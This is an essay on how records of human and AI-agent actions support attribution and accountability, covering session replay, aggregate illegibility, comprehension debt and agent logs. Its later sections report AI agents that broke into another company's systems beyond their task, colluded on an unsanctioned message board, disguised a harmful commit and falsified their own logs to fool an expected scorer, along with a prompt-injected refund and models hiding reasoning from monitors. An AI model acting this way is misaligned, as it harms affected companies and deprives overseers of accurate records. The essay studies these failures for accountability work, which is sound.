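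With the fixed list of 20 questions, an outsider can both see 20 of the driver's inputs and test the effect of each one. The list reveals less than a conversation would, because questions written in advance can't reflect what the planner has worked out so far. It also falls between endpoint action and involved interaction in the paper's scheme. Still, it suggests that attribution gets harder mainly when questions depend on earlier answers, and that the number of questions matters less.

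Sometimes there is also no single decision to find. In the paper's example, a machine tries to guess a number that is the sum of two others. It asks whether one of them is even, then whether the other is. Neither answer alone settles whether the sum is even, but together they do. Both answers determined the result, so even a better record couldn't trace it to just one of them.

### Replaying the session with one answer changed

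When questions depend on earlier answers, an investigator could try restarting the logged session at one of the person's answers, changing that answer, and letting the model continue. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes such reruns as the closest approximation to an individual step's contribution.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool that does this for AI agents. In one example, a customer's message to a support agent contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund, and writes a confirmation. The log clearly shows which step issued the refund, but the mistake came earlier, when the agent decided to issue it. Reading the log is an unreliable way to find such a step. When language models were used to do this on a benchmark of failed sessions, the best method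 identified the right step only about 14% of the time.

Shah's tool reruns the session many times from each step and compares how often the reruns end badly. This comparison can make a harmless early step look important, because restarting there also gives the agent another chance at every later decision. Shah therefore looks for the last step where rerunning still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain. The tool found the right step in artificial processes where Shah had planted the cause, but that is much easier than explaining a real session.

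Models usually choose each word partly at random, so a replay can end differently even if nobody changes anything. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why turning this randomness off doesn't fully solve the problem. Servers process several users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which the computer adds numbers, which can change how it rounds them. *BlockLock* (2026) describes how these rounding differences can change which of two almost equally likely words the model chooses, after which the texts diverge.

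Engineers can now make a model's outputs reproducible, with less slowdown than before. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the Lab produced 1,000 identical outputs from one model, but the first version of its method cut the amount of work the server could do by about 61.5%. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports making outputs independent of other users' requests while adding only 4% to 17% to the time per piece of text. However, the company running the model has to set this up before the session, so an investigator can't add it eight months later.

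Exact repetition also doesn't show what a different answer would have done, because the new wording may lead to different random choices. One remedy is to save the random numbers behind the model's original choices and reuse them with the changed wording. In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) tried this with a model that configured a simulated mobile network, and also estimated the network's random conditions from the logged results. Their predictions of how a different instruction would have affected data speeds had about half the error of running the system again (0.15 against 0.28).

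The vendor may have withdrawn the original model or replaced it under the same name. If a replay uses a new model, a different result could come from the changed answer, the new model, or both. Shah's tool can swap models deliberately to test whether another one would have behaved differently, but this is useful only if the investigator knows about the swap. A company that runs its own copy of a model can avoid the problem by keeping that copy.

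If an investigator reruns the exchange with one answer changed, the model may ask the person something it never asked originally, and somebody has to answer. Saving more data about the model doesn't provide that answer. The logged answers may not fit the new questions. The person could answer again, but she now knows what went wrong. Another model could imitate her, but the result would depend on how good the imitation was.

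The effect of a decision can depend heavily on how the person and the AI respond to it. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, simulated a clinician and an AI treating a patient with sepsis. In one case where treatment failed, they estimated that treatment would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10. About 46% of that effect came from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and the rest from changes in the patient's condition. A replay that kept the later decisions as logged would miss how those decisions would have changed.

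They could estimate this because their clinician was a formula with a set probability of overriding the AI. They also had to make assumptions about how chance works in the simulation, and they say such assumptions often fail in practice. A hospital's log records what a real clinician did, but not what she would have done if the patient had responded differently.

### The merge in one click or forty turns

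Suppose the engineer had built the retry code with the model over 40 turns, instead of accepting it in one piece. At turn 3, she says that retries must survive a server restart, and the model suggests a queue. At turn 12, in answer to a question from the model, she says to wait 10 seconds for the bank before treating a payment as failed. At turn 27, the model suggests labeling each payment so the bank can reject duplicates, and she says to leave that for later. The bank sometimes takes 20 seconds to reply, so the code tries again while the first payment is still going through, and the customer pays twice.

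| Question | One approval | Forty turns, with the session saved |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | She merged the code, and the model wrote it | She merged the code, and both of them shaped it |
| What act did they perform? | A merge | The same merge, after a series of recorded choices |
| What did the artifact contain? | The exact text | The exact text, and what she and the model said about parts of it |
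| For what reasons did they act? | Probably that the tests passed | Some reasons for the design, such as surviving a restart |

For the double charges, the longer session is easier to explain and attribute. Her colleague can see that she chose ten seconds and postponed the labels. He can test whether these choices mattered without replaying the conversation. He can change the ten seconds to 60 in the code and check whether the double charges stop, then restore the original setting and try adding the labels.

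Either change would stop them, so each choice could seem fully responsible. For such cases, Shah's tool uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each step contributes across different combinations of the others. When Shah planted a failure that needed two mistakes, the tool gave the mistakes almost equal shares, 0.44 and 0.45. The colleague only needs to know that both choices were necessary and who made them, though a court dividing damages might want such figures.

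He could also use a short replay to find out whether her answer at turn 3 led to the queue. He would generate the model's next reply 100 times with her original answer and 100 times with the requirement to survive a restart removed from it. If the model proposed a queue 95 times with the requirement and 20 times without it, the requirement made the queue much more likely. He would need the original model for this, but none of her later answers. He would find it harder to tell whether a different answer at turn 3 would have prevented the double charges, because the discussions at turns 12 and 27 might never have happened.

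The transcript needs to include the model's side of the conversation. If the model had written "Ten seconds is typical, shall I use that?" and she had replied "yes", a log of only her answers would make the figure look like her idea. Baum and Laux call it "hybrid intelligence" when a person's judgment depends on the machine's representations and could not have had the same content without them. A replay could show that her "yes" mattered, but not whether she would have come up with ten seconds by herself.

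The number of turns is also a poor measure of how much she contributed, since she might have typed "continue" in 30 of them. Chiodo and colleagues warn that frequent interaction can hide superficial engagement. They also warn that it is hard to prove a question was a real query, because this requires knowing where other answers could have led.

If nobody saved the session, Git would contain the same name, code and four-word message as before. Even if her colleague knew she had used a model, he couldn't tell from that record whether she or the model had chosen the ten seconds. But he would have a better chance of finding out by asking her, because this time she had made that choice herself.

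## Can many reviewed actions add up to something nobody can explain?

The engineer could tell her colleague why the code waited ten seconds, because she chose that figure herself. But suppose two teams had caused the double charges. In March, an engineer cuts the time the system waits before retrying a payment from 30 seconds to 10, because customers are complaining about a slow checkout. The company's bank always replies within two seconds, so the reviewer approves the change. In June, another engineer starts sending some payments through a cheaper bank, which occasionally takes 20 seconds to reply. The reviewer checks that payments go through and approves that change too. Now, when the new bank is slow, the system retries the payment before the bank has replied, and the customer pays twice.

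| Question | March change | June change | The double charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | A named engineer and reviewer | A different engineer and reviewer | Nobody in particular |
| What act did they perform? | They shortened the wait | They added a bank | No single act |
| What did the artifact contain? | One changed number | A few hundred new lines | Both texts, in separate places |
| For what reasons did they act? | The checkout was slow | The new bank charged less | None |

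This is a small case of *aggregate illegibility*, in which each action is recorded and reviewed but nobody can explain their combined effect. An investigator could probably work out the explanation in a day with only two changes, but with hundreds it might take so long that nobody ever does.

Reviewers miss such effects partly because they don't see the whole system. Software teams usually review a *pull request*, which shows the lines the author wants to add, alter or remove, and the reviewer has to remember the rest. If the June reviewer last read the retry code in January, she remembers a 30-second wait, so a bank that takes 20 seconds looks safe. The March reviewer could not have seen the problem, because the company had only one bank at the time. A manager may later approve the release that contains both changes, but usually because others have already approved each one.

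Rules can combine in the same way. Suppose a government pays two benefits to people on low incomes, and each falls by 55p for every extra £1 a person earns. A minister has signed each scheme and could defend its rate. But somebody who receives both loses £1.10 in benefits for every extra £1 they earn, so earning more leaves them poorer, although no minister decided that it should.

### 19,900 pairs

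Suppose the payment system receives 200 separately approved changes in a year. Each one can combine with 199 others, and dividing by two avoids counting any pair twice:

200 × 199 ÷ 2 = 19,900 pairs

Someone who spent a minute on each pair would need 332 hours, or just over eight working weeks. With 400 changes, there would be 79,800 pairs, about four times as many. Some faults occur only when three changes coincide, and 200 changes can form 1,313,400 groups of three.

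Most pairs of changes are harmless, such as a new button colour and a new tax rate. If one pair in a thousand can cause trouble, only about 20 matter. An engineer could study 20 pairs in a day or two, but would first have to identify them. Git reports a conflict when two people alter the same lines, but the March and June changes could be in different files, connected only by the time a bank takes to reply.

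The search is much easier once something has gone wrong. If the colleague can reproduce the double charge, Git's "bisect" command lets him test the version halfway through the history, rule out half of the changes, and repeat. Eight tests are enough for 200 changes. But bisecting finds only the change that completed the fault, not the earlier change it depended on. Here the search will end at the June change, because the double charges started there. If the company had added the cheaper bank first and shortened the wait afterwards, it would have ended at the shorter wait.

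### From intellectual debt to comprehension debt

In 2019 Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, named a related problem "intellectual debt". People take on this debt when they accept a machine's answers without independently looking for the theory behind them, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Intellectual Debt* (2019). The term adapts "technical debt", which programmers use for shortcuts that save time now but create more work later.

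Zittrain points out in *Intellectual Debt*, a later book chapter based on his essay, that medicine has long run up this kind of debt. Chemists discovered aspirin in 1897, but nobody could explain how it worked until 1995. Zittrain doesn't think people should refuse a useful drug for that reason, but he worries about unexplained answers multiplying, because each new drug may react badly with any of the earlier ones. Doctors often learn about these interactions only after the drug is on sale and patients become ill.

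Zittrain's simplest example of an interaction involved no machine learning. In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen learned that the cheapest copy of an ordinary used book about flies cost more than $1.7 million on Amazon, and the next cheapest cost $2.1 million. Eisen compared the prices over several days and found that one seller always charged 99.83% of the other's price, while the other charged 127.059% of the first's. Each round of changes therefore raised both prices by about 27%. At that rate, a $100 book passes $1.7 million after 41 rounds.

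Each seller had a sensible rule and could have explained it. The first wanted to be slightly cheaper than the competition. The other, Eisen guessed, didn't have the book and planned to buy the first seller's copy if anyone ordered it. The two rules made no sense together, but an outsider was able to explain the result from a few days of prices. Until then, nobody had a reason to look at both sellers together.

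Zittrain sees an important difference between intellectual debt and technical debt. Technical debt usually belongs to an organisation that looks after a particular system, but intellectual debt can build up between systems that nobody formally connected. There may then be no organisation keeping a record of the whole.

According to *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026), the programmer Jason Gorman introduced the term "comprehension debt" in 2025. It is a more local problem than Zittrain's intellectual debt, where there may be no theory for anyone to learn. A team with comprehension debt could still learn what it needs by studying the code. Ahmad stresses that a team can have this debt even when its code is good and passes its tests, because the debt is a gap in what people know about the code.

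Researchers don't yet agree on the terms. Ahmad uses "comprehension debt" for a team's lack of understanding. Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, report that some writers use it for an individual's lack of understanding and call the team's version "cognitive debt". Tavantzis and colleagues also describe "intent debt", the loss of the reasons behind decisions, which affects the fourth question. Whether anyone can explain the combined result of many actions depends more on the team's understanding than on any individual's, since a gap in one person's knowledge does little harm if a colleague can fill it.

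### What students and developers report

Ahmad studied 621 diaries by 207 undergraduates at Karlstad University in Sweden. The students spent eight weeks building an app in teams of four to six, and could use AI however they liked. Some accepted code they didn't understand and struggled later in the project when they had to change it. One found it hard to understand even the simplest syntax. Others avoided this by rewriting the AI's code before using it.

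Another pattern in the diaries is closer to aggregate illegibility. Students often pasted a single function or error message into a chatbot that had no access to the rest of the project. The answer might suit the fragment but not fit the team's database or naming conventions. A chatbot used this way has even less information about the rest of the system than a reviewer working from memory. Tools with access to the whole project gave better suggestions, though one student found such a tool poor at debugging.

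The diaries didn't count towards grades, so students had less reason to make themselves look good. But they came from a single course, and Ahmad didn't compare them with the students' code or test what the students understood. The study identifies ways comprehension debt can arise but doesn't measure how common each one is.

Professionals describe similar problems on a larger scale. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 people who build AI agents for software engineering at 12 organisations, then surveyed 80 others. One interviewee said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had started to give up reading them. At 400 lines an hour, 20,000 lines would take 50 hours, more than a normal working week.

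Another interviewee found the same thousand lines of code in two places, along with a function that nothing used. The AI had added a new version without removing the old one, so readers had to understand both. A reviewer could easily approve such an addition because the old version doesn't appear in the pull request.

Lyu and colleagues also describe changes that no one at the company approved. If a product relies on another company's model, that company can change how the product behaves by updating the model, and the product team's own history would show no change that day.

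Some developers knowingly put off understanding AI-generated code. One told the interviewers, "I know there is a landmine in the AI-generated code", but said he had to keep going. Lyu and colleagues define comprehension debt as understanding that people knowingly postpone. This would make the debt partly visible, because a team could list the parts it had accepted without understanding, though not the gaps it didn't know about.

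The interviews and the survey also have limits. Fifteen of the 20 interview participants worked at large technology companies, and all 20 build the kind of product they were describing. The survey asked people how much they agreed with statements drawn from the interviews, which is a weaker test than asking them to describe their own experience first.

Tavantzis and colleagues collected 76 articles, posts and papers published between February 2025 and September 2026, most of them by practitioners. Several describe debt that stays hidden while the tests pass, until somebody has to fix an urgent fault. One writer contrasts a ten-minute fix by someone who understands the system with a four-hour investigation when nobody does. Another complains that the code survives without the justification for it.

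Tavantzis and colleagues don't report how often each complaint appears, because people who write publicly about AI may be unusually enthusiastic or sceptical. These writers also influence each other. The number of sources peaked in March 2026, a month after a widely read post by the software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey popularised the term "cognitive debt".

None of these three studies measured understanding directly. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (Mahmoud, 2026) suggests that teachers could do so by asking students some time later to explain, test and modify the software and justify its design. Tavantzis and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which people who let AI steer their work could finish the tasks but were significantly worse at explaining them. But another controlled experiment found no maintenance penalty when later developers extended code that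 people had written with AI, according to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). Both results could be right, since a developer may be able to extend code safely without being able to explain all of it.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

He and colleagues studied the complete pull request history of a medium-sized software company, which is better evidence than self-reports. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

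| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The first row shows a 2.09-fold increase among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months. AI probably didn't cause all of it. After allowing for company-wide trends, He and colleagues estimate the gain from AI at about 1.46-fold. Even that estimate is uncertain, because the developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. For legibility, however, the cause of the increase matters less than the amount people had to review.

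The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times. The number of possible pairs of changes grows roughly with the square of the number of changes, so there would have been nearly ten times as many pairs. Most would be harmless, especially since the company had hundreds of separate code repositories. The remaining human review also became thinner. The share of pull requests with a written human comment fell by almost half, while the share that a person approved without comment stayed at about half.

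Despite this, quality showed no sign of collapsing. A revert is a pull request that undoes an earlier one, so reverts should have become more common if lighter review had let through far more bad code. Instead, they made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair.

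The steady merge rate is weaker evidence. The share of pull requests that didn't merge rose from 9% to 15%, although He and colleagues call the merge rate "essentially flat". They also point out that a merge shows less about quality once reviewers become more lenient or software does more of the reviewing.

Flat revert numbers are not evidence that anyone understood the code, because developers leave code in place when it seems to work, whether or not they know why. To revert a change, somebody also has to notice a problem and trace it to that change. In the double-charge case, the company could revert the March change or the June change, or it could keep both and write a third that blocks duplicate payments, which would not count as a revert. A two-week window would also miss problems that appear later, such as double charges that start eight months after a merge. He and colleagues acknowledge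 that their measures do not cover defects, incidents or how easy the code is to maintain.

This was a single company, and an unusually favourable case because it paid for AI tools without limiting their use. The wider evidence on review is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, including prominent AI developers. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a small number of very productive people may account for most of it.

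In open-source projects, the contributors who know the least about the surrounding code may also get the least scrutiny. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that about two-thirds of pull requests made by a person working with AI came from people with no ownership of the code they were changing. Maintainers closed most of the AI-assisted pull requests without an explicit review. They also approved those from people with little ownership faster than those from core members, the reverse of the pattern for work done without AI. Some of these changes may have been too trivial to need much review, but newcomers are the least likely to know what else their changes could affect.

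### Failures that nobody decided on

Accumulated changes caused serious failures long before AI wrote much code. In 2012, the Royal Bank of Scotland installed a routine update to the software that processed its transactions, and millions of customers couldn't withdraw money or make payments. One man spent a weekend in jail because he couldn't pay his bail. The bank took days to work out what had gone wrong and process the transactions again in the right order. Zittrain attributes the failure to technical debt, the result of years of hasty additions that made the system harder to understand.

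People can have a record of every action and still disagree about what caused the outcome. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, automated trading briefly wiped more than $1 trillion off American share prices. Exchanges record every order, and the records showed who made each trade and what they did. But American regulators still needed almost five months to publish an explanation, and some market specialists disputed it. In 2015, prosecutors charged a London trader with contributing to the crash, although the regulators' report hadn't mentioned him. Nobody had reviewed the trades one by one, however, so the crash differs from a case in which a person approved every step.

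Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a similar possibility for AI agents in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*. An agent can use add-ons called skills, which different developers write. Each skill might pass its own safety review, yet an agent that combines several could break a regulation in a way that no review of a single skill would have caught. This scenario is hypothetical, but they cite research in which combining individually valid skills made an agent perform worse.

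It is harder to establish whether separately approved, AI-assisted changes have already combined to cause a serious outage or policy failure. He and colleagues didn't measure incidents, and the interviews, diaries and articles mostly describe difficulties in general terms. An outage investigation might not settle the question either, because a company that traced the fault only to the last change would report an ordinary bug.

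### Modules, tests and summaries

Most large organisations manage even though no single person understands everything they do. Tavantzis and colleagues note that effective software teams work by knowing who understands what. On this view, the engineer doesn't need to know how the new bank behaves, as long as she knows whom to ask. One of the writers they quote argues that lost understanding is a human problem that AI only amplifies.

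Engineers also reduce the number of interactions by dividing systems into modules, which are parts that affect each other only through a few defined connections. Suppose the 200 changes are spread evenly over ten modules. Each module then has 20 changes, which form 190 pairs. That makes 1,900 pairs in all, plus 45 possible connections between modules, or about a tenth of the original 19,900. But this reduction depends on the defined connections covering everything one module needs from another. A written rule that banks must reply within ten seconds would have stopped the June change, but nobody had a reason to write one in March, because the only bank replied in two seconds.

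A test of the whole system checks all 200 changes together, so nobody has to list the pairs. If the company had tested a payment with a simulated bank that replies after 20 seconds, it would have found the double charge before any customer did, but somebody would still have had to think of testing a slow bank.

AI might help most by finding the dangerous pairs. A model could compare all 19,900 overnight and flag the suspicious ones. Suppose it finds all 20 dangerous pairs but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. An engineer would then have about 219 pairs to check, and about one in 11 would be a real problem. Checking them would be tedious but possible, and far quicker than eight weeks of reading. Real models would presumably miss some of the 20, and the engineer couldn't tell how many.

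A model can also summarise a year of changes for a new colleague, but only if people wrote down what mattered. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees said that some knowledge passes only by word of mouth. He can ask a developer why a piece of code is the way it is, but the model can't. A writer quoted by Tavantzis and colleagues considers AI explanations a useful starting point but no substitute for the team deciding what it believes.

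Some developers think that people won't need this understanding for much longer. One interviewee compared AI to compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions a machine can run. Programmers once checked a compiler's output, but most now never look at it. Developers could also keep the specification and the tests and have AI rewrite the software whenever it needs to change. This could preserve the reasons for the design better than old code does, if the specification includes them. But a compiler follows the published rules of a programming language, whereas a model has to interpret ambiguous requests and may interpret the same one differently the next time. If the specification doesn't mention slow banks, the new version too might charge customers twice.

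All these methods work better when people talk about the system, and code review is one of the main times they do. Before adding the new bank, the June engineer could have asked the March engineer whether a 20-second reply would cause trouble. If the March engineer had chosen the ten seconds herself, she would probably have seen the problem at once.

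## Do AI agents' logs leave a worse record than people do?

The project's history doesn't show whether the June engineer thought about the retry code before she added the slower bank. Git recorded the lines she changed, but not the files she opened or what she remembered of them. If an AI agent had made the change, its log could have listed every file it opened, every command it ran and every result it got back. An investigator could have searched that log for the file that sets the ten-second wait. If it wasn't listed, the agent had added the bank without looking at that file.

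People leave almost no record of what they read and think, so an organisation that wants a complete record might do better to let software act and keep its logs.

| Question | What a person usually leaves | What an agent's full log can contain |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | A name that leads to one human being | The model, session and account, but not always the person who started it |
| What act did they perform? | The final act and its date | Every step, in order |
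| What did the artifact contain? | The finished text | The finished text, the drafts and the material the model worked from |
| For what reasons did they act? | Whatever they wrote down, and their answers when somebody asks | Reasoning that the model wrote before it acted |

The log is clearly better on the second question and often on the third, but it helps outsiders only if they can access it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports the conclusions of a workshop of 30 experts, points out that a supervisor may see only an agent's final output when the important event happened several steps earlier, and that another company may hold the logs.

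The people an agent affects may have even less access. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) reviews 63 public papers and documents about AI agents. Thirty-seven clearly described a way to monitor what the agent did, but only one clearly described a way to challenge it. If an agent cancels the wrong passenger's booking, the airline may have a complete log while the passenger has no record to cite when she complains. But companies may have procedures that these documents don't mention.

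### What investigators learned from 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks when hundreds of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later gave three outside researchers six days on its premises to examine the agents' behaviour. Two of them work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Nobody had approved the agents' individual steps, so the case is a good test of what machine records can show when no person carries out the decisions.

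The researchers had the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. To test how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and had an AI system search for the action that produced each one. It found the exact action for 93 and the likely agent behind another six, whereas few offices could trace 100 random sentences in their files to the moment someone typed them.

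The transcripts also contained reasons that a person would probably not have written down. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the scope of its task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another called the activity malicious and did not take part.

Recording agents' reasoning alongside their actions helped expose false explanations. One agent proposed a harmful change to a Hugging Face project and called it "isolated diagnostics" in the commit message. A reader with only the project's history might have believed that, but the transcript showed what the change was for.

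The agents' records did not do well by Scott's test of whether a stranger can understand a record without a local guide. The log was harder to use than a staff list because agents chose their own names on the message board, often based on their tasks. The researchers at first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in a joint project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, partly to find out how the company had put the datasets together.

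### What the transcripts left out

The first set of transcripts that OpenAI supplied was very incomplete. The company had selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the METR researchers tried to trace 15 messages about the attack, they could find the writers of only three. OpenAI then repeated the check on a larger scale and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the agents' activity. It supplied a broader set for the third visit, raising the share to a little over 90%. Outsiders who relied on the first set would have had a detailed record without knowing how much was missing.

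Other gaps remained:

- The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the researchers had to estimate them.
- A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the researchers don't know why.
- OpenAI had erased an earlier message board on 6 July, when it replaced the system that hosted it.
- OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, could redact non-public information, and limited the report to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning.

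Some agents also falsified their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts, the log showed a false result or a different command from the one the agent had run. The researchers found only small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler cases.

The agents' reasoning shows that they did this because they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI had not set up such a check. The case for human execution rests partly on the premise that people who expect questions will act on reasons they can state, but these agents expected to be checked and tried to change what the checker would see. People falsify records too, as DocX's employees did when they signed as Linda Green. Still, an organisation that relies on logs should keep them where the agent can't reach them.

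Investigators can sometimes replay an agent's session with one thing changed, which they can't do with a person. But the METR researchers couldn't rerun the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

They also did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, which was outside the agreed scope. The Decoder reports that METR wants full investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and accepts that this could take weeks or months. An agent's log starts when the agent starts running, after that training, so even a complete log would not show whether training reinforced the misbehaviour.

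### Who reads the log?

The 1,300 transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. If they averaged five million tokens, or about 3.75 million words, each would take 250 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading them all would take one person about 156 years of 40-hour weeks.

The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and checked selected passages themselves. They used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which were themselves hard to follow. One agent missed a large amount of data in an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

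GPT-5.6 Sol also had a conflict of interest of a sort, since about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Its write-up of the "isolated diagnostics" message did not make clear that the message was deceptive. The researchers saw no sign that it had lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed.

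The account of the agents' motives depends partly on these readers. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour, they tagged 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it. They tagged 21 as wanting to help other agents or the group, and an agent could have several tags. The researchers did not have time to check the tags carefully, so the evidence for what the agents did is much firmer than the evidence for why they did it, even though both came from the same transcripts.

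A human manager who approves an agent's work each day faces the same problem of volume on a smaller scale. She can read the agent's summary or have another model read the log, but her knowledge of what happened then depends on software.

### Is a model's written reasoning its real reason?

Current models usually write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act. An investigator can then read reasoning written at the time of the decision, whereas a person may explain a decision only months later. But the written reasoning may leave out what determined the decision.

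*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what changed their answers. The models answered multiple-choice questions, some of which included a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. People were about as bad at reporting a hint in Maier's experiment with the cords.

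Asking the model afterwards does not solve the problem. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a GPT-4-era paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, warns that an agent asked to justify past behaviour is likely to invent its reasons. People also invent reasons, but an investigator can look for a person's emails from the time or ask a colleague what that person said. For an agent, the best substitute for such evidence is usually the reasoning it wrote at the time.

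Newer tests measure whether a model can control what appears in its reasoning. A model that can't will have difficulty writing reasoning that misleads an investigator. The results looked encouraging in March 2026. *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* (Bishop, 2026) reports that 13 models mostly failed when OpenAI told them to follow simple rules in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. By September, one measure of this control had risen from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, according to the trade publication Forkast.

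Astra's reasoning also reveals less. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that OpenAI tested how well a monitor could detect misbehaviour from what its models write, and found a "substantial decrease" for Astra compared with earlier models. OpenAI says in its safety overview that models like Astra could evade its monitoring under adversarial conditions, though this finding comes largely from tests in which it told the model to do so. The company found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and says Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

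A model can behave better than its predecessor and still leave a poorer record of why it acted. Researchers had anticipated this risk. Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a mid-2025 paper describing written reasoning as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents.

Astra uses a design that repeats some of its internal computation, so it can do more of its work without writing anything down. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they feared other companies would copy and extend this design until people could not follow models' reasoning at all. An agent's log would still contain every command, but anyone reading it would have to infer the agent's reasons from its actions, as people often do with each other.

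The Anthropic experiment tested whether models mention what influenced them, while OpenAI's tests concern control and the detection of misbehaviour. A model could leave out the professor's remark without trying to hide it. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that a model's reasoning includes everything that influenced it, even if the model is well behaved.

### What gets lost when people copy and paste

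People who carry out an AI's advice can also damage a record that software would have kept intact. Suppose a council officer asks a chatbot to summarise 300 responses to a consultation on parking charges. The chatbot writes that most respondents support a higher charge. She pastes the summary into a briefing, and her director later copies that sentence into a public report.

The council's document system records who saved each file and when. But when the officer pastes in the chatbot's text, the system doesn't record her instructions, the chatbot's name or the responses it worked from. A resident who doubts the word "most" would have to trace the sentence from the director to the officer, and then to her chat, which may be in her personal account, if she kept it. If she uploaded just 200 of the responses by mistake, only the chat would show it.

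If an agent had drafted the briefing inside the council's own system, its log could have linked the sentence to the files the agent read. The officer's involvement puts a person's name on the briefing but breaks that link. A careful officer could note where the paragraph came from, but the document system doesn't require it.

The Auditor General of Ontario found conditions in which this could easily happen. Microsoft Copilot Chat was the only generative AI website the provincial government had approved for its staff, but it accounted for about 6% of their use of such sites between 22 April and 18 August 2025. Other popular sites accounted for 94%. These are shares of usage, not of staff. Over roughly the same period, 12,000 of about 55,000 staff visited around 400 AI-related websites, and Microsoft's security software rated 244 of those sites unsafe.

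The ministry in charge could see which sites staff visited and the size of the questions and files they sent, but not what they did there. The audit covered leaks of personal information but not whether staff pasted the answers into official documents. If they did, the ministry's monitoring could not have shown which sentences came from a chatbot. Using the approved tool might not have helped a later investigator either, because its data protection feature deletes prompts and responses after a certain time.

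### Keeping the session as well as the signature

An organisation can both have a person carry out a decision and keep the AI session that led to it. If the engineer's company had saved her session and linked it to the merge, her colleague could have read why the model proposed a queue and then asked her whether she had considered anything else.

This combined record is at least as good as either part alone on each of the four questions, but it still wouldn't show whether she read the code. If the session showed that the model displayed all 4,000 lines and she approved them 40 seconds later, that would be strong evidence that she hadn't. A gap of three hours would be ambiguous, because she might have been reading or at lunch. To find out, the company would have to monitor her screen or eyes, which most employees would reasonably resent.

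Storing agents' transcripts costs less than reading them. At about four characters per token, 1,300 transcripts of five million tokens each would take up about 26 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Reading them is expensive, as the $400,000 in credits suggests. Having a model check every session as it happened would cost an organisation even more. Shavit and colleagues estimate that having the same model review all of an agent's output could double the cost of running the agent.

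Privacy is a harder problem, as it is with recorded consultations. Jenkins and colleagues describe a paradox in which the logs that make an AI system accountable can also become surveillance. Anyone who can read a log to investigate a mistake can also read it for other purposes.

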